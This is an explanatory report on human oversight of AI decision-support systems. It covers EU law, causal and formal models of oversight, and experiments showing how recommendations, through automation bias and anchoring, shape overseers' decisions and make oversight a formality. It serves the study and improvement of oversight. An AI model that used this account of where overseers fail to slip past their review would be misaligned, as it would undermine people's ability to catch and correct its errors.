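# Human oversight when an AI system's recommendations shape the overseer

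## The problem: a check that is influenced by what it checks

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving a person the task and the power to monitor an AI system's output and step in when it goes wrong. Legislators and AI developers rely on it where a system's mistakes could do serious harm, such as in medicine, policing, lending, hiring and public benefits. Often, the system recommends something and a person accepts or rejects it. But that person has usually read the recommendation before deciding, and it influences her decision. This raises doubts about whether the decision is still hers and whether it still serves as a check on the system.

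In a fictional but ordinary benefits office, a system compares several thousand claims with tax and address records overnight. In the morning, a caseworker sees one of the claims on her screen under a red banner that reads "probable fraud, 87%". A line below says that the claimant's declared income doesn't match an employer's records. She can stop the payment, which may cause an honest claimant to miss the rent, or let it continue, which may mean the office goes on paying a fraudster. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, used a similar case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), in which a welfare system meets income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. The EDPS wanted the system to alert a person at that point and, where necessary, hand the claim over.

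The office's software is a *decision-support system*, which gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation and formally leaves the decision to them. Here, *recommendation* means everything the caseworker sees of the output before deciding, including the flag, the banner, the 87% and the line of explanation. The EDPS points out that by the time the caseworker sees it, the system has already determined which data are relevant and drawn a series of inferences from them. Charlotte Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the result in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024) as a rapid estimate that comes without objective means of assessing it.

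The caseworker is the *overseer*, the person responsible for accepting, changing or rejecting the system's output. She reads the output, perhaps opens the file, forms an *intention* (a settled plan to accept or reject), and clicks. No payment stops unless she clicks, so she is a *human in the loop*. If she were a *human on the loop*, the system would stop payments by itself and she could only block or reverse the stop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies such roles by their causal position.

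### What the overseer is there to do

The office has her review cases partly to catch errors. The employer's records may be a month out of date or belong to someone else with the same name, and a phone call would reveal that. The EDPS reflects this purpose when it defines *effective* oversight as human involvement that tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Her review also means that somebody answers for the decision. Finally, it gives a claimant who is about to lose an income another person to look at the case and listen, which people might want even if the software never made mistakes.

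An office can easily get one of these without the others. A line of code that discards every flag based on an outdated address would catch errors without anyone exercising judgment. A caseworker who signs off on every flag gives the office someone to blame but catches no errors. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of overseers in safety-critical tasks, describes such a trade-off. Decision support that restricts what the overseer can do may prevent more accidents, but it weakens the causal connection between her actions and the outcome, and in the extreme case makes her a scapegoat.

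In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein doubts that oversight fulfils any of its usual rationales, which he lists as system performance, human agency and the placing of responsibility. He reads the empirical studies as consistently showing no gain in performance, but he also criticises them for relying on highly stylised experiments and treating all oversight as one thing. That criticism somewhat weakens his case, because if the experiments generalise badly, they can't show that oversight fails everywhere.

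### What EU law takes for granted

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (version consolidated to 27 July 2026) covers oversight of *high-risk* systems, a legal category for uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output.

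The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls *automation bias*. Psychologists use the term for following a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. They think the clause is badly aimed because it places the duty on the provider, while the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here, the benefits office). They also expect the clause to be hard to enforce, because proving that a decision was biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and nobody knows this for many oversight decisions.

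Article 14 acknowledges that recommendations influence overseers. It is based on the assumption that an overseer who knows about this influence and has the power to override the recommendations can still do the job.

None of this binds the benefits office yet. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as those under EU safety legislation. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The earlier date is the relevant one for fraud flags, since Annex III covers access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems already in service before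 the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that installs its software in time could therefore run it unchanged for almost four more years.

*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, an older rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. On a natural reading of "solely", a caseworker's click is enough to exempt the decision from the article, however little thought went into the click. The EDPS lists among the mistaken assumptions about oversight deployers' belief that no automated decision has occurred as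 long as a human takes the final step.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed that belief in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weighting as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, and the CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" affects the applicant significantly. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision,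 the CJEU reasoned, the applicant could get an explanation from neither SCHUFA nor the bank, which generally doesn't have the information.

According to Barot's summary, the Court found the bank employees' intervention not meaningful because they never contested the score. The Court's reasoning on Article 22 contains no such finding. It is based on how strongly the outcome follows the score and does not consider what the bank's staff thought.

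It is less clear how far the ruling applies to the benefits office. Part of its reasoning depends on there being three parties, and an office that runs its own system may well hold the information the claimant would want. The GDPR also allows national law to authorise automated decisions, and its recitals mention fraud monitoring as one such purpose. But according to the CJEU, such a law must give the claimant at least a right to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision. This brings the caseworker back into the process, but the ruling does not specify how independent of the score she then has to be.

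(Article 22 itself may change. The European Commission proposed amending it, but a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation.)

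### The argument in four steps

A sceptic can turn the worry into an argument against oversight of this whole type:

1. Oversight has meaning only if the overseer's decision can depart from the output for the overseer's own reasons.
2. Outputs shape the overseer's intention.
3. A decision shaped by the thing overseen is not the overseer's own.
4. So oversight has no meaning.

Premise 1 states a necessary condition for oversight. It is a conceptual claim, so no experiment could refute it, but other sources support part of it. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override, and Barot writes that oversight must offer a genuine alternative to the system's output if it is to be more than a formality. The phrase "for the overseer's own reasons" goes beyond both. The premise needs it because a caseworker who rejected one in ten flags at random would regularly depart from the system's output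 without exercising oversight.

Premise 2 is empirical, and few people who have looked into it reject it entirely. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes operators who stay responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their judgement by redistributing their attention and confidence. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to grade suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the grade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing wears down the capacities it requires. Finding out how large the influence is, and in which cases it occurs, requires experiments on automation bias.

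Premise 3 is also conceptual, and it is where the argument is most open to objection, because taken at face value it seems to prove too much. If a colleague tells a caseworker, "I'd check the employer's dates on that one", the remark shapes what the caseworker intends, but nobody concludes that the decision has become the colleague's. The sceptic can reply that the caseworker isn't there to check her colleague, whereas an auditor is there to check the books, so she has a problem if she takes her idea of the right figures from them. That's fair, but it concerns whether the audit is any good. Premise 3 is about whose decision it is, and an auditor's opinion could be entirely her own and still be worthless as a check.

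The word "shape" is also ambiguous. The EDPS says that when an operator accepts an output *primarily because* a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under a system's influence. Most people would accept the EDPS's view of an operator who defers in this way, but premise 3 covers far more, since it applies to every decision the output influenced. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if "shape" has a single meaning that is weak enough for the evidence to support premise 2 and strong enough in premise 3 that the decision is no longer the overseer's own. Even if a particular decision was not the caseworker's own, she may still have been *able* to depart from the output, which is all that premise 1 requires.

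### A diagram of the example

The terms of causal analysis make some of this precise. A *variable* is anything that can take different values. We can describe the benefits office with three variables: the case file F (all the evidence on the claim), the recommendation R (flag or no flag, ignoring its wording), and the decision D (stop or continue). An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

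```
case file (F) -----------------> decision (D)
      |                               ^
      |                               |
      +-----> recommendation (R) -----+
```

The system computes the recommendation R from the file F. The caseworker then reaches her decision D from both, so D = h(F, R), where h is her way of deciding. For simplicity, the diagram leaves out her intention, which comes just before D.

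An *intervention* sets one variable from outside while the rest of the mechanism stays as it is. For example, someone in the IT department deletes the flag from a claim without changing the file or the caseworker's habits. Analysts write this as do(R = no flag). A *counterfactual* states what would have happened in a particular case under such a change. One example is "The caseworker stopped this payment, but she would have let it continue without the flag." If that statement is true, the flag was *difference-making* for this decision. In symbols, for a file f, h(f, flag) ≠ h(f, no flag).

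Watching the office at work is no substitute for intervening. Flagged claims end in stopped payments more often than unflagged ones, but they would do so even if the caseworker never looked at the flags, provided that the system is any good, because the flagged files contain more evidence of fraud. Suppose that 100 flagged claims reach her. In 60 of them the file shows plain fraud, and she would stop the payment with or without a flag. In 10 she finds a document that clears the claimant, and she lets the payment continue despite the flag. The other 30 are murky, and there she goes along with the flag, though without it she would have let the payments continue. Her decisions agree with the system in 90 cases out of 100, and the flag made a difference in 30. A colleague who never opens a file and waves through ten claims at random shows the same 90. (The finding in SCHUFA, that banks almost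 always refuse after a low score, is a figure of this observed kind. It was enough for the Court's purpose, which was to protect the applicant, but it can't tell a bank that defers from a bank that agrees.)

The caseworker can't decide the same claim afresh both with and without the flag, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Experimenters instead assign recommendations at random across many decisions and compare averages.

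Premise 2 of the four-step argument requires some files for which changing R changes D, and there are 30. Premise 1 requires some files for which D departs from a flag because of something the caseworker found, and there are 10. Both premises are true of the same person in the same week, so a caseworker can be influenced by the recommendations and still depart from some of them. The sceptic therefore needs premise 3 to take the argument further. The 10 departures were possible because evidence could reach the decision directly from the file, as the long arrow at the top of the diagram shows. That arrow is missing for the colleague who never opens a file. The evidence reaches his decision only through the recommendation, so a document that clears the claimant can't help her unless the system has already taken it into account.

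## What a human decision must contribute to count as oversight

According to premise 1 of the sceptic's argument, oversight is meaningful only if the overseer's decision can depart from the system's output for her own reasons. "Can" might mean that the software has a reject button, that the caseworker would notice a bad flag, or that she would act on what she noticed. Installing the button doesn't ensure that she would notice a bad flag or act on it.

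### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux define a person as in the loop if every run of the decision process needs her contribution to produce an output. She is on the loop if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it intervenes, but she could intervene to prevent, change or override that output. They call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

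Requiring a caseworker's approval to stop a payment is different from only letting her object, though the difference can look trivial on a screen. If she goes home sick, no payments stop under the first rule, while every flagged payment stops under the second.

Her position also depends on the process. The caseworker is in the loop for stopping payments. Payments on unflagged claims, including any frauds the system misses, go out without her approval, so for those she is at most on the loop, and only if she can open the files.

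Timing also matters. Baum and Laux judge it by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, not by the number of hours that pass. If overnight flags are held for a morning review, the reviewer can still correct each decision. Someone who reads the logs a week later can only improve future flags, and someone who sets limits influences decisions that nobody has made yet.

Two borderline cases bear on premise 1. In the first, the office requires a signature before it stops a payment. The person who signs is in the loop even if she gives the case no thought. In the second, a supervisor could block any stop, reads the case, agrees with the system and does nothing. The payment stops, as it would have without her. Baum and Laux accept that her watching made no causal difference to this decision, but they don't consider it idle, because she would have prevented a defective output.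 They think much of effective oversight consists of such vigilance.

If they are right, premise 1 has to be about what the overseer would have done had the evidence been different. An overseer can agree with every flag for a month and still satisfy the premise, provided the flags were sound. In the notation D = h(F, R), suppose the flag stays the same but the file now includes a document that clears the claimant. If the caseworker's decision would change to "continue", she was a check on the system even in the weeks when she overruled nothing. A colleague who approves every flag is not a check, because he would stop the payment with either file.

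Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A person whose click the process needs is, in that capacity, part of the process. The caseworker therefore has two roles, running the process and overseeing it. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, and an office could reasonably call her an overseer anyway. But their warning about combining the roles applies whatever she is called. Running the process keeps her engaged and familiar with it, and may deprive her of the distance she needs to criticise it.

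### Judging alongside the system or through it

Two people in the same causal position can arrive at their judgements in different ways, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension, which runs by degrees from *complementary* to *hybrid* arrangements. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the system each produce an assessment, and the two are brought together at the point of decision. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgement depends on how the system represents the situation, and she couldn't have formed a judgement with the same content without it. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay is a clear example of a hybrid arrangement.

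Baum and Laux's most relevant example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts automatically and she can override them, so she is on the loop. Over time, though, its predictions have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger, and she relies on that sense even when she overrides an alert. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious because effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if one caseworker learned what fraud tends to look like from home visits and phone calls, and another learned it from three years of the system's red banners. Both have the same button, but the second may share the system's blind spots.

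Their test is whether the person could *in principle* have formed the same judgement by independent means, which is a low bar. They classify a judge who uses a recidivism score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as complementary, because she weighs the score alongside her own legal reasoning. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same case to illustrate *anchoring*. A high score makes the judge more likely to see a high risk, because she becomes selectively aware of information that fits it. Both descriptions can be true of the same judge if she could have reached her own view of the defendant but in fact started from the score.

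Removing the score before the judge sees it also removes the anchor, but the clinician's sense of danger, reshaped by the system, persists after the hospital switches off an alert. In the notation, a flag influences today's decision through R, whereas years of flags change h, the caseworker's way of deciding. An experiment that removes flags from some claims detects the influence through R but leaves h unchanged, so it can make a long-serving caseworker look more independent than she is.

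### Counting the points where the human can affect the result

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models human oversight using the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can compute. A program T runs until it reaches a special state, then passes the contents of its tape, w, to an outside source f. It receives f(w) and continues. In the paper's model, T is the software together with the workflow, and f is the human.

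A call to the human is a *real query* if the computation forks at that point and the branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. The option to halt the machine with no output doesn't count as a branch. This yields three classes:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program calls on the human but never with a real query. The program alone determines the output, as a total function does in mathematics, and she can only let it through or halt it. A route planner that offers the driver one route to take or leave is of this type.
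- In *endpoint action*, there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a problem into a single question for the oracle. The route planner now offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, there is more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and later queries can depend on earlier answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, answers a series of questions, and may end up with advice to take the train.

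Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups by source: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. The classes are prone to different failures.

| Class | In the benefits office | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The caseworker lets a stop through or blocks it | Automation bias, fatigue, too little courage to halt the process; machine errors that nobody examines |
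| Endpoint action | She sees the flag and chooses between stopping, reducing and continuing the payment | Incomplete or incomprehensible output, too little time, one biased judgement with no backup |
| Involved interaction | The software asks her along the way whether the employer's record is current and what the claimant reported | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that add up, many small answers that barely change the result |

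Their example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel could influence the car's decisions only by braking or taking over. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying what it had detected, and gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone, but the warning came too late to help anyway, since 0.2 seconds is roughly human reaction time. Their example of endpoint action is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame. The alarm system alerted the monitoring office to the fire but did not give its exact location, and a guard first climbed to the attic of the wrong building.

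If blocking a payment stop counts as producing no output, the caseworker is a trivial monitor. But if "continue paying" is also an output, she answers a real query and performs an endpoint action. The second description seems better, since the claimant's rent depends as much on a decision to continue as on a decision to stop. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop either way.

A harder problem for the formalisation is that recommendations can influence people in ways that undo the classification. Chiodo and colleagues describe the bank in the SCHUFA case as formally an endpoint action that "slipped back" to trivial monitoring, because it deferred completely to the score. (Like Barot, they attribute this finding to the Court, which didn't make it.) This slip required no change to the program, only a difference in how the humans answered.

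The paper treats f as fixed from the developer's point of view. The human needn't be consistent, and might even flip a coin each morning, but the developer has at best a very weak influence on her answers and must design around them. Decision-support systems break this assumption because people build them to influence answers. The developer who chooses the red banner and displays the 87% determines part of w. If nearly every caseworker clicks "stop" on seeing that screen, the developer can predict the answer, f(w), without knowing what else is in the file. According to the paper, developers need a human where they can't predict or program the answer, so a caseworker whose answer depends only on the flag adds nothing that code couldn't supply.

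Chiodo and colleagues recommend asking the overseer real queries more often, partly because a human can't just approve a question that has no yes-or-no answer. This would probably reduce the crudest rubber-stamping, but it would also give the system more chances to shape the overseer's answers, since the software chooses and words the questions. They concede that biases can accumulate over many queries and that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. They also find that accountability weakens, because the more often human and machine hand the work back and forth, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution caused a wrong decision.

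### Four conditions, and which of them a recommendation can damage

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. The caseworker needs to know that employers' records can be out of date and that she can phone to check.
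- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the courses open to her and then carry it out. A person who is too exhausted to concentrate lacks it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the people concerned.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so the paper sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four factors come in degrees, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much is enough. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where researchers from several disciplines adopted the same four factors. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement, which the law alone can't supply.

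Recommendations threaten some of the four conditions more than others. They don't reduce the overseer's causal power, because the reject button works the same whatever the system recommends. An office can therefore retain the power to override that Article 14 requires, even if nobody there ever sees a reason to use it.

Epistemic access is the condition most exposed to the recommendation's influence. An anchored caseworker notices what fits the flag, and one with automation bias relies on the flag instead of looking for herself. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as a possible aid to oversight, since it leaves the overseer fewer to review. But if the system under review makes the selection, she won't see the cases it missed. A flag may also direct her to a mismatch that she would never have found among several thousand claims. Whether a recommendation improves or degrades her knowledge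 depends largely on whether she then opens the file.

Overseers usually keep their self-control when a system persuades them. A caseworker convinced by the 87% figure could still click "continue", but she doesn't think she should. The danger to self-control builds up slowly. When a system works well for months, people can rationally turn their attention to other tasks, and if nothing goes wrong, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure of self-control or a sign that the overseer's intentions no longer fit her role.

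"Intention" has two meanings here. In premise 2 it means the caseworker's plan to accept or reject a particular output, while in the fourth condition it means the aims she brings to the job. A flag can change her plan in seconds without weakening her desire to protect honest claimants, so evidence for premise 2 doesn't show that her aims are no longer fitting. Her workplace may do more harm to those aims. If she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful flag stand.

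An overseer can meet all four conditions even if a recommendation influences her. The conditions also don't mention her own reasons, although the self-control condition comes close. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" include reasons through conditions called tracking and tracing.

### Why the override rate doesn't measure oversight

An office can't reliably tell whether its caseworkers meet these conditions by counting how often they reject the system's output. In an invented example, a system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and four overseers each review all 100 outputs.

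| Overseer | Outputs rejected | Wrong outputs among them | Right outputs among them | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong outputs | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 10 at random (expected values) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Catches some errors and makes a few | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, ten of them wrong. An overseer who rejects ten at random will, on average, catch one of the wrong outputs. She then accepts nine wrong outputs and overturns nine right ones, making 18 errors. Her override rate is the same as a perfect overseer's, but she makes eight more errors than an overseer who accepts everything.

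More generally, if an overseer rejects k outputs and c of them are wrong, she leaves 10 − c wrong outputs in place and adds k − c errors of her own, for a total of 10 + k − 2c. Rejecting outputs therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment is four times as bad as wrongly continuing a fraudster's, the caseworker should reject a flag if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above one in five.

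*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. In those terms, an office should compare the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects with the share of right outputs that she rejects. A perfect overseer rejects all the wrong outputs and none of the right ones. An overseer who rejects 10% of outputs at random will reject about 10% of each kind, so her rejections give no information about which outputs are wrong. The paper also judges oversight by how far it reduces harm, and the most demanding form of this standard includes harm from the overseer's own interventions.

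Other measures have similar weaknesses. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents the ResQu model, which defines a person's responsibility as the expected share of her unique contribution to the outcome and treats this as a measure of meaningful human control. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer used the model to predict how people behave with classification aids of differing ability, and concluded that putting a human into the loop doesn't ensure a meaningful contribution. ResQu is a sensible tool for detecting rubber-stamping. But it would seem to assign more responsibility to an overseer who rejects recommendations at random than to one who accepts them all, because the random rejections don't come from the system, even though they make the results worse.

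How busy overseers are doesn't show whether they are exercising oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that produced code. They tested the code and checked its results, but didn't gather the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. The study concludes that no single proxy, including the correctness of the final result, shows whether someone is really overseeing an agent. That is plausible, since someone who approves everything will have a perfect record in a month when the system makes no mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at correction rates together with the reasons for rejections, review times and qualitative reviews of individual cases.

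Reviews of individual cases come closest to what premise 1 needs, because they can show what a decision depended on. The premise is defensible if it requires that, in at least some cases where the output is wrong, evidence from a source other than the output would change the overseer's decision. The overseer in the last row of the table can meet that requirement even if she accepted the six remaining wrong outputs only because the system recommended them.

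## How far recommendations change what overseers decide

Most experiments on assisted decisions support premise 2 of the sceptic's argument, that a system's outputs shape the overseer's intention. The experiments record only the decision, but someone who clicks "stop" normally intends to stop. The size of the influence varies between experiments, and in several of them people would have done better to follow the system more.

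### Lenders and recruiters

The experiment most like the benefits office case comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to lend to or hire in the summer of 2023. The Commission publicised the results in January 2025.

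The applicants were real people. Earlier in 2023, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had played a trust game. In the game, a borrower received 100 units of experimental money, turned them into 300 and decided how much to send back. The researchers trained models to predict from someone's profile how well they had done. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

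Each of the 1,411 professionals picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Each overall grade came with a breakdown by characteristic, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved or how much that person had paid back.

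The professionals who had a model paid little attention to the grades. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout, but they earned no more than the professionals who had no model. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

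Even this weak influence changed who got picked. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who saw the fair grades, and it turned into a preference for men among those who saw the generic grades, which strongly favoured men. The grades had an effect even after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics, so it wasn't just that the professionals and the model happened to like the same people. (The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.)

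Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. This fairly describes how often they followed the grades, but the little advice they took was enough to reverse a gender bias. The researchers also write that professionals overrode the fair model to favour the kind of applicant they liked. Their regressions don't really support this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one. The grades seem to have affected choices independently of those preferences.

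The EU Policy Lab, which presented the study for the Commission, concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems right for this task, but the incentives were part of the cause. The generic model was the more accurate of the two (just over 91% against about 85% in the researchers' own checks), so a professional who rejected its advice to be fair could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The overseers may therefore have partly lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, which more independence from the system would not give them.

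### Attention, confidence and standards

A flag can change a caseworker's decision by more than one route. Suppose she stops a payment once her confidence that the claim is fraudulent, p, reaches some bar, t. Her confidence depends on the evidence she has looked at, e, and on the recommendation, R. She stops the payment if p(e, R) ≥ t, and the flag can affect any part of this:

- It can change her *attention*, and so e. She opens the employer's record, which the flag mentions, and skips the claimant's letter.
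- It can change her *confidence*. She reads the same pages as she would have read anyway, but comes away surer that the claim is fraudulent.
- It can change her *standard*, t. Without a flag she would have phoned the employer before stopping anything, and with a flag the mismatch on the screen will do.

With a wrongful stop still counting four times as much as a wrongful payment, her bar for stopping the payment should be 80%. Say the file alone leaves her 30% confident of fraud, which is odds of 3 to 7. Among claims with similar files, the system flags fraudulent claims four times as often as honest ones, so a flag should move her to odds of 12 to 7, or about 63%. That is a large and reasonable influence, but 63% is still below her bar, so the payment should continue. If she stops it, she has either given the flag too much weight or lowered her bar, and no one can tell which from the click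 alone.

The condition about files that look like this one matters because the system may have flagged the claim only for the mismatch she has already read about. In that case, the flag gives her no new information, and she should stay at 30%. Moving to 63% would count the mismatch twice.

To tell the three effects apart, an experimenter needs to know what people looked at, how confident they were about each case, and whether they acted with less confidence than they would otherwise have required. The Joint Research Centre's experiment can't separate the effects because everyone saw the same six characteristics on one screen, and the researchers asked about confidence only after the last choice.

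### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, and the researchers picked one that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

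In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the model declined 6%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had prepared in advance, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, they also asked participants how confident they were, and half the participants won $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

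| | Declined to answer | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no stakes | 1% | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI, stakes | 2% | 73.5 | 17% |

With money at stake, people asked the model for help a little less often (4.93 times out of six, against 5.44) and got more answers right, but they hardly declined to answer any more often. When the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, declining rose from 2% to 8% among those with AI, still far below the 41% among those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as a flag does, and cut declining from 35% to 1% when there were no stakes.

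Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may alter the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer, which would be a changed standard in the terms used above. But the averages fit a simpler explanation just as well. Confidence more than doubled when there were no stakes, and people who feel surer will decline less often even if their threshold stays the same. If AI lowered the threshold, people would answer at levels of confidence at which they would otherwise have declined. The researchers collected both confidence ratings and refusals, so their data could separate the two effects if someone compared how often people with and without AI declined at the same level of confidence.

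Participants had no film to rewatch and no file to open, so differences in their attention to evidence can explain little of the result. This makes the experiment better controlled than an office, where a caseworker can phone someone for more information.

Gullibility alone doesn't explain the result either. The researchers argue that deferring to a model this bad can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know how bad it was, and anyone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot had some reason to expect them here. More advanced models that the researchers tried often got the easier questions right. Participants had no way to notice that this case was different, and their confidence didn't indicate a problem.

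*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of work on human-AI interaction and learning, provides some wider support for an effect on confidence. Koch argues that using language models can improve what people produce while making them worse judges of their own performance. Using the models also seems to flatten the usual relation between competence and confidence, so that skilled and unskilled users end up about equally sure of themselves. An overseer affected in this way would have trouble knowing which of her decisions to double-check.

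### Pilots, radiologists and students

The older research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The gap of 50 percentage points is large, but the paper doesn't give the number of pilots, so it's hard to know how precise the percentages are.

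We can't tell from the gap why the pilots complied. A pilot would have shut down the wrong engine whether he never looked at the indicators or looked at them and trusted the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call it *weak* automation bias when someone doesn't consult the contrary evidence, and *strong* automation bias when someone is aware of that evidence and follows the system anyway. Weak automation bias is a failure of attention, while strong automation bias must work through confidence or standards, because the person already has the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence but find the strong form more troubling, because the operator gives the system's output more authority than what she can see for herself.

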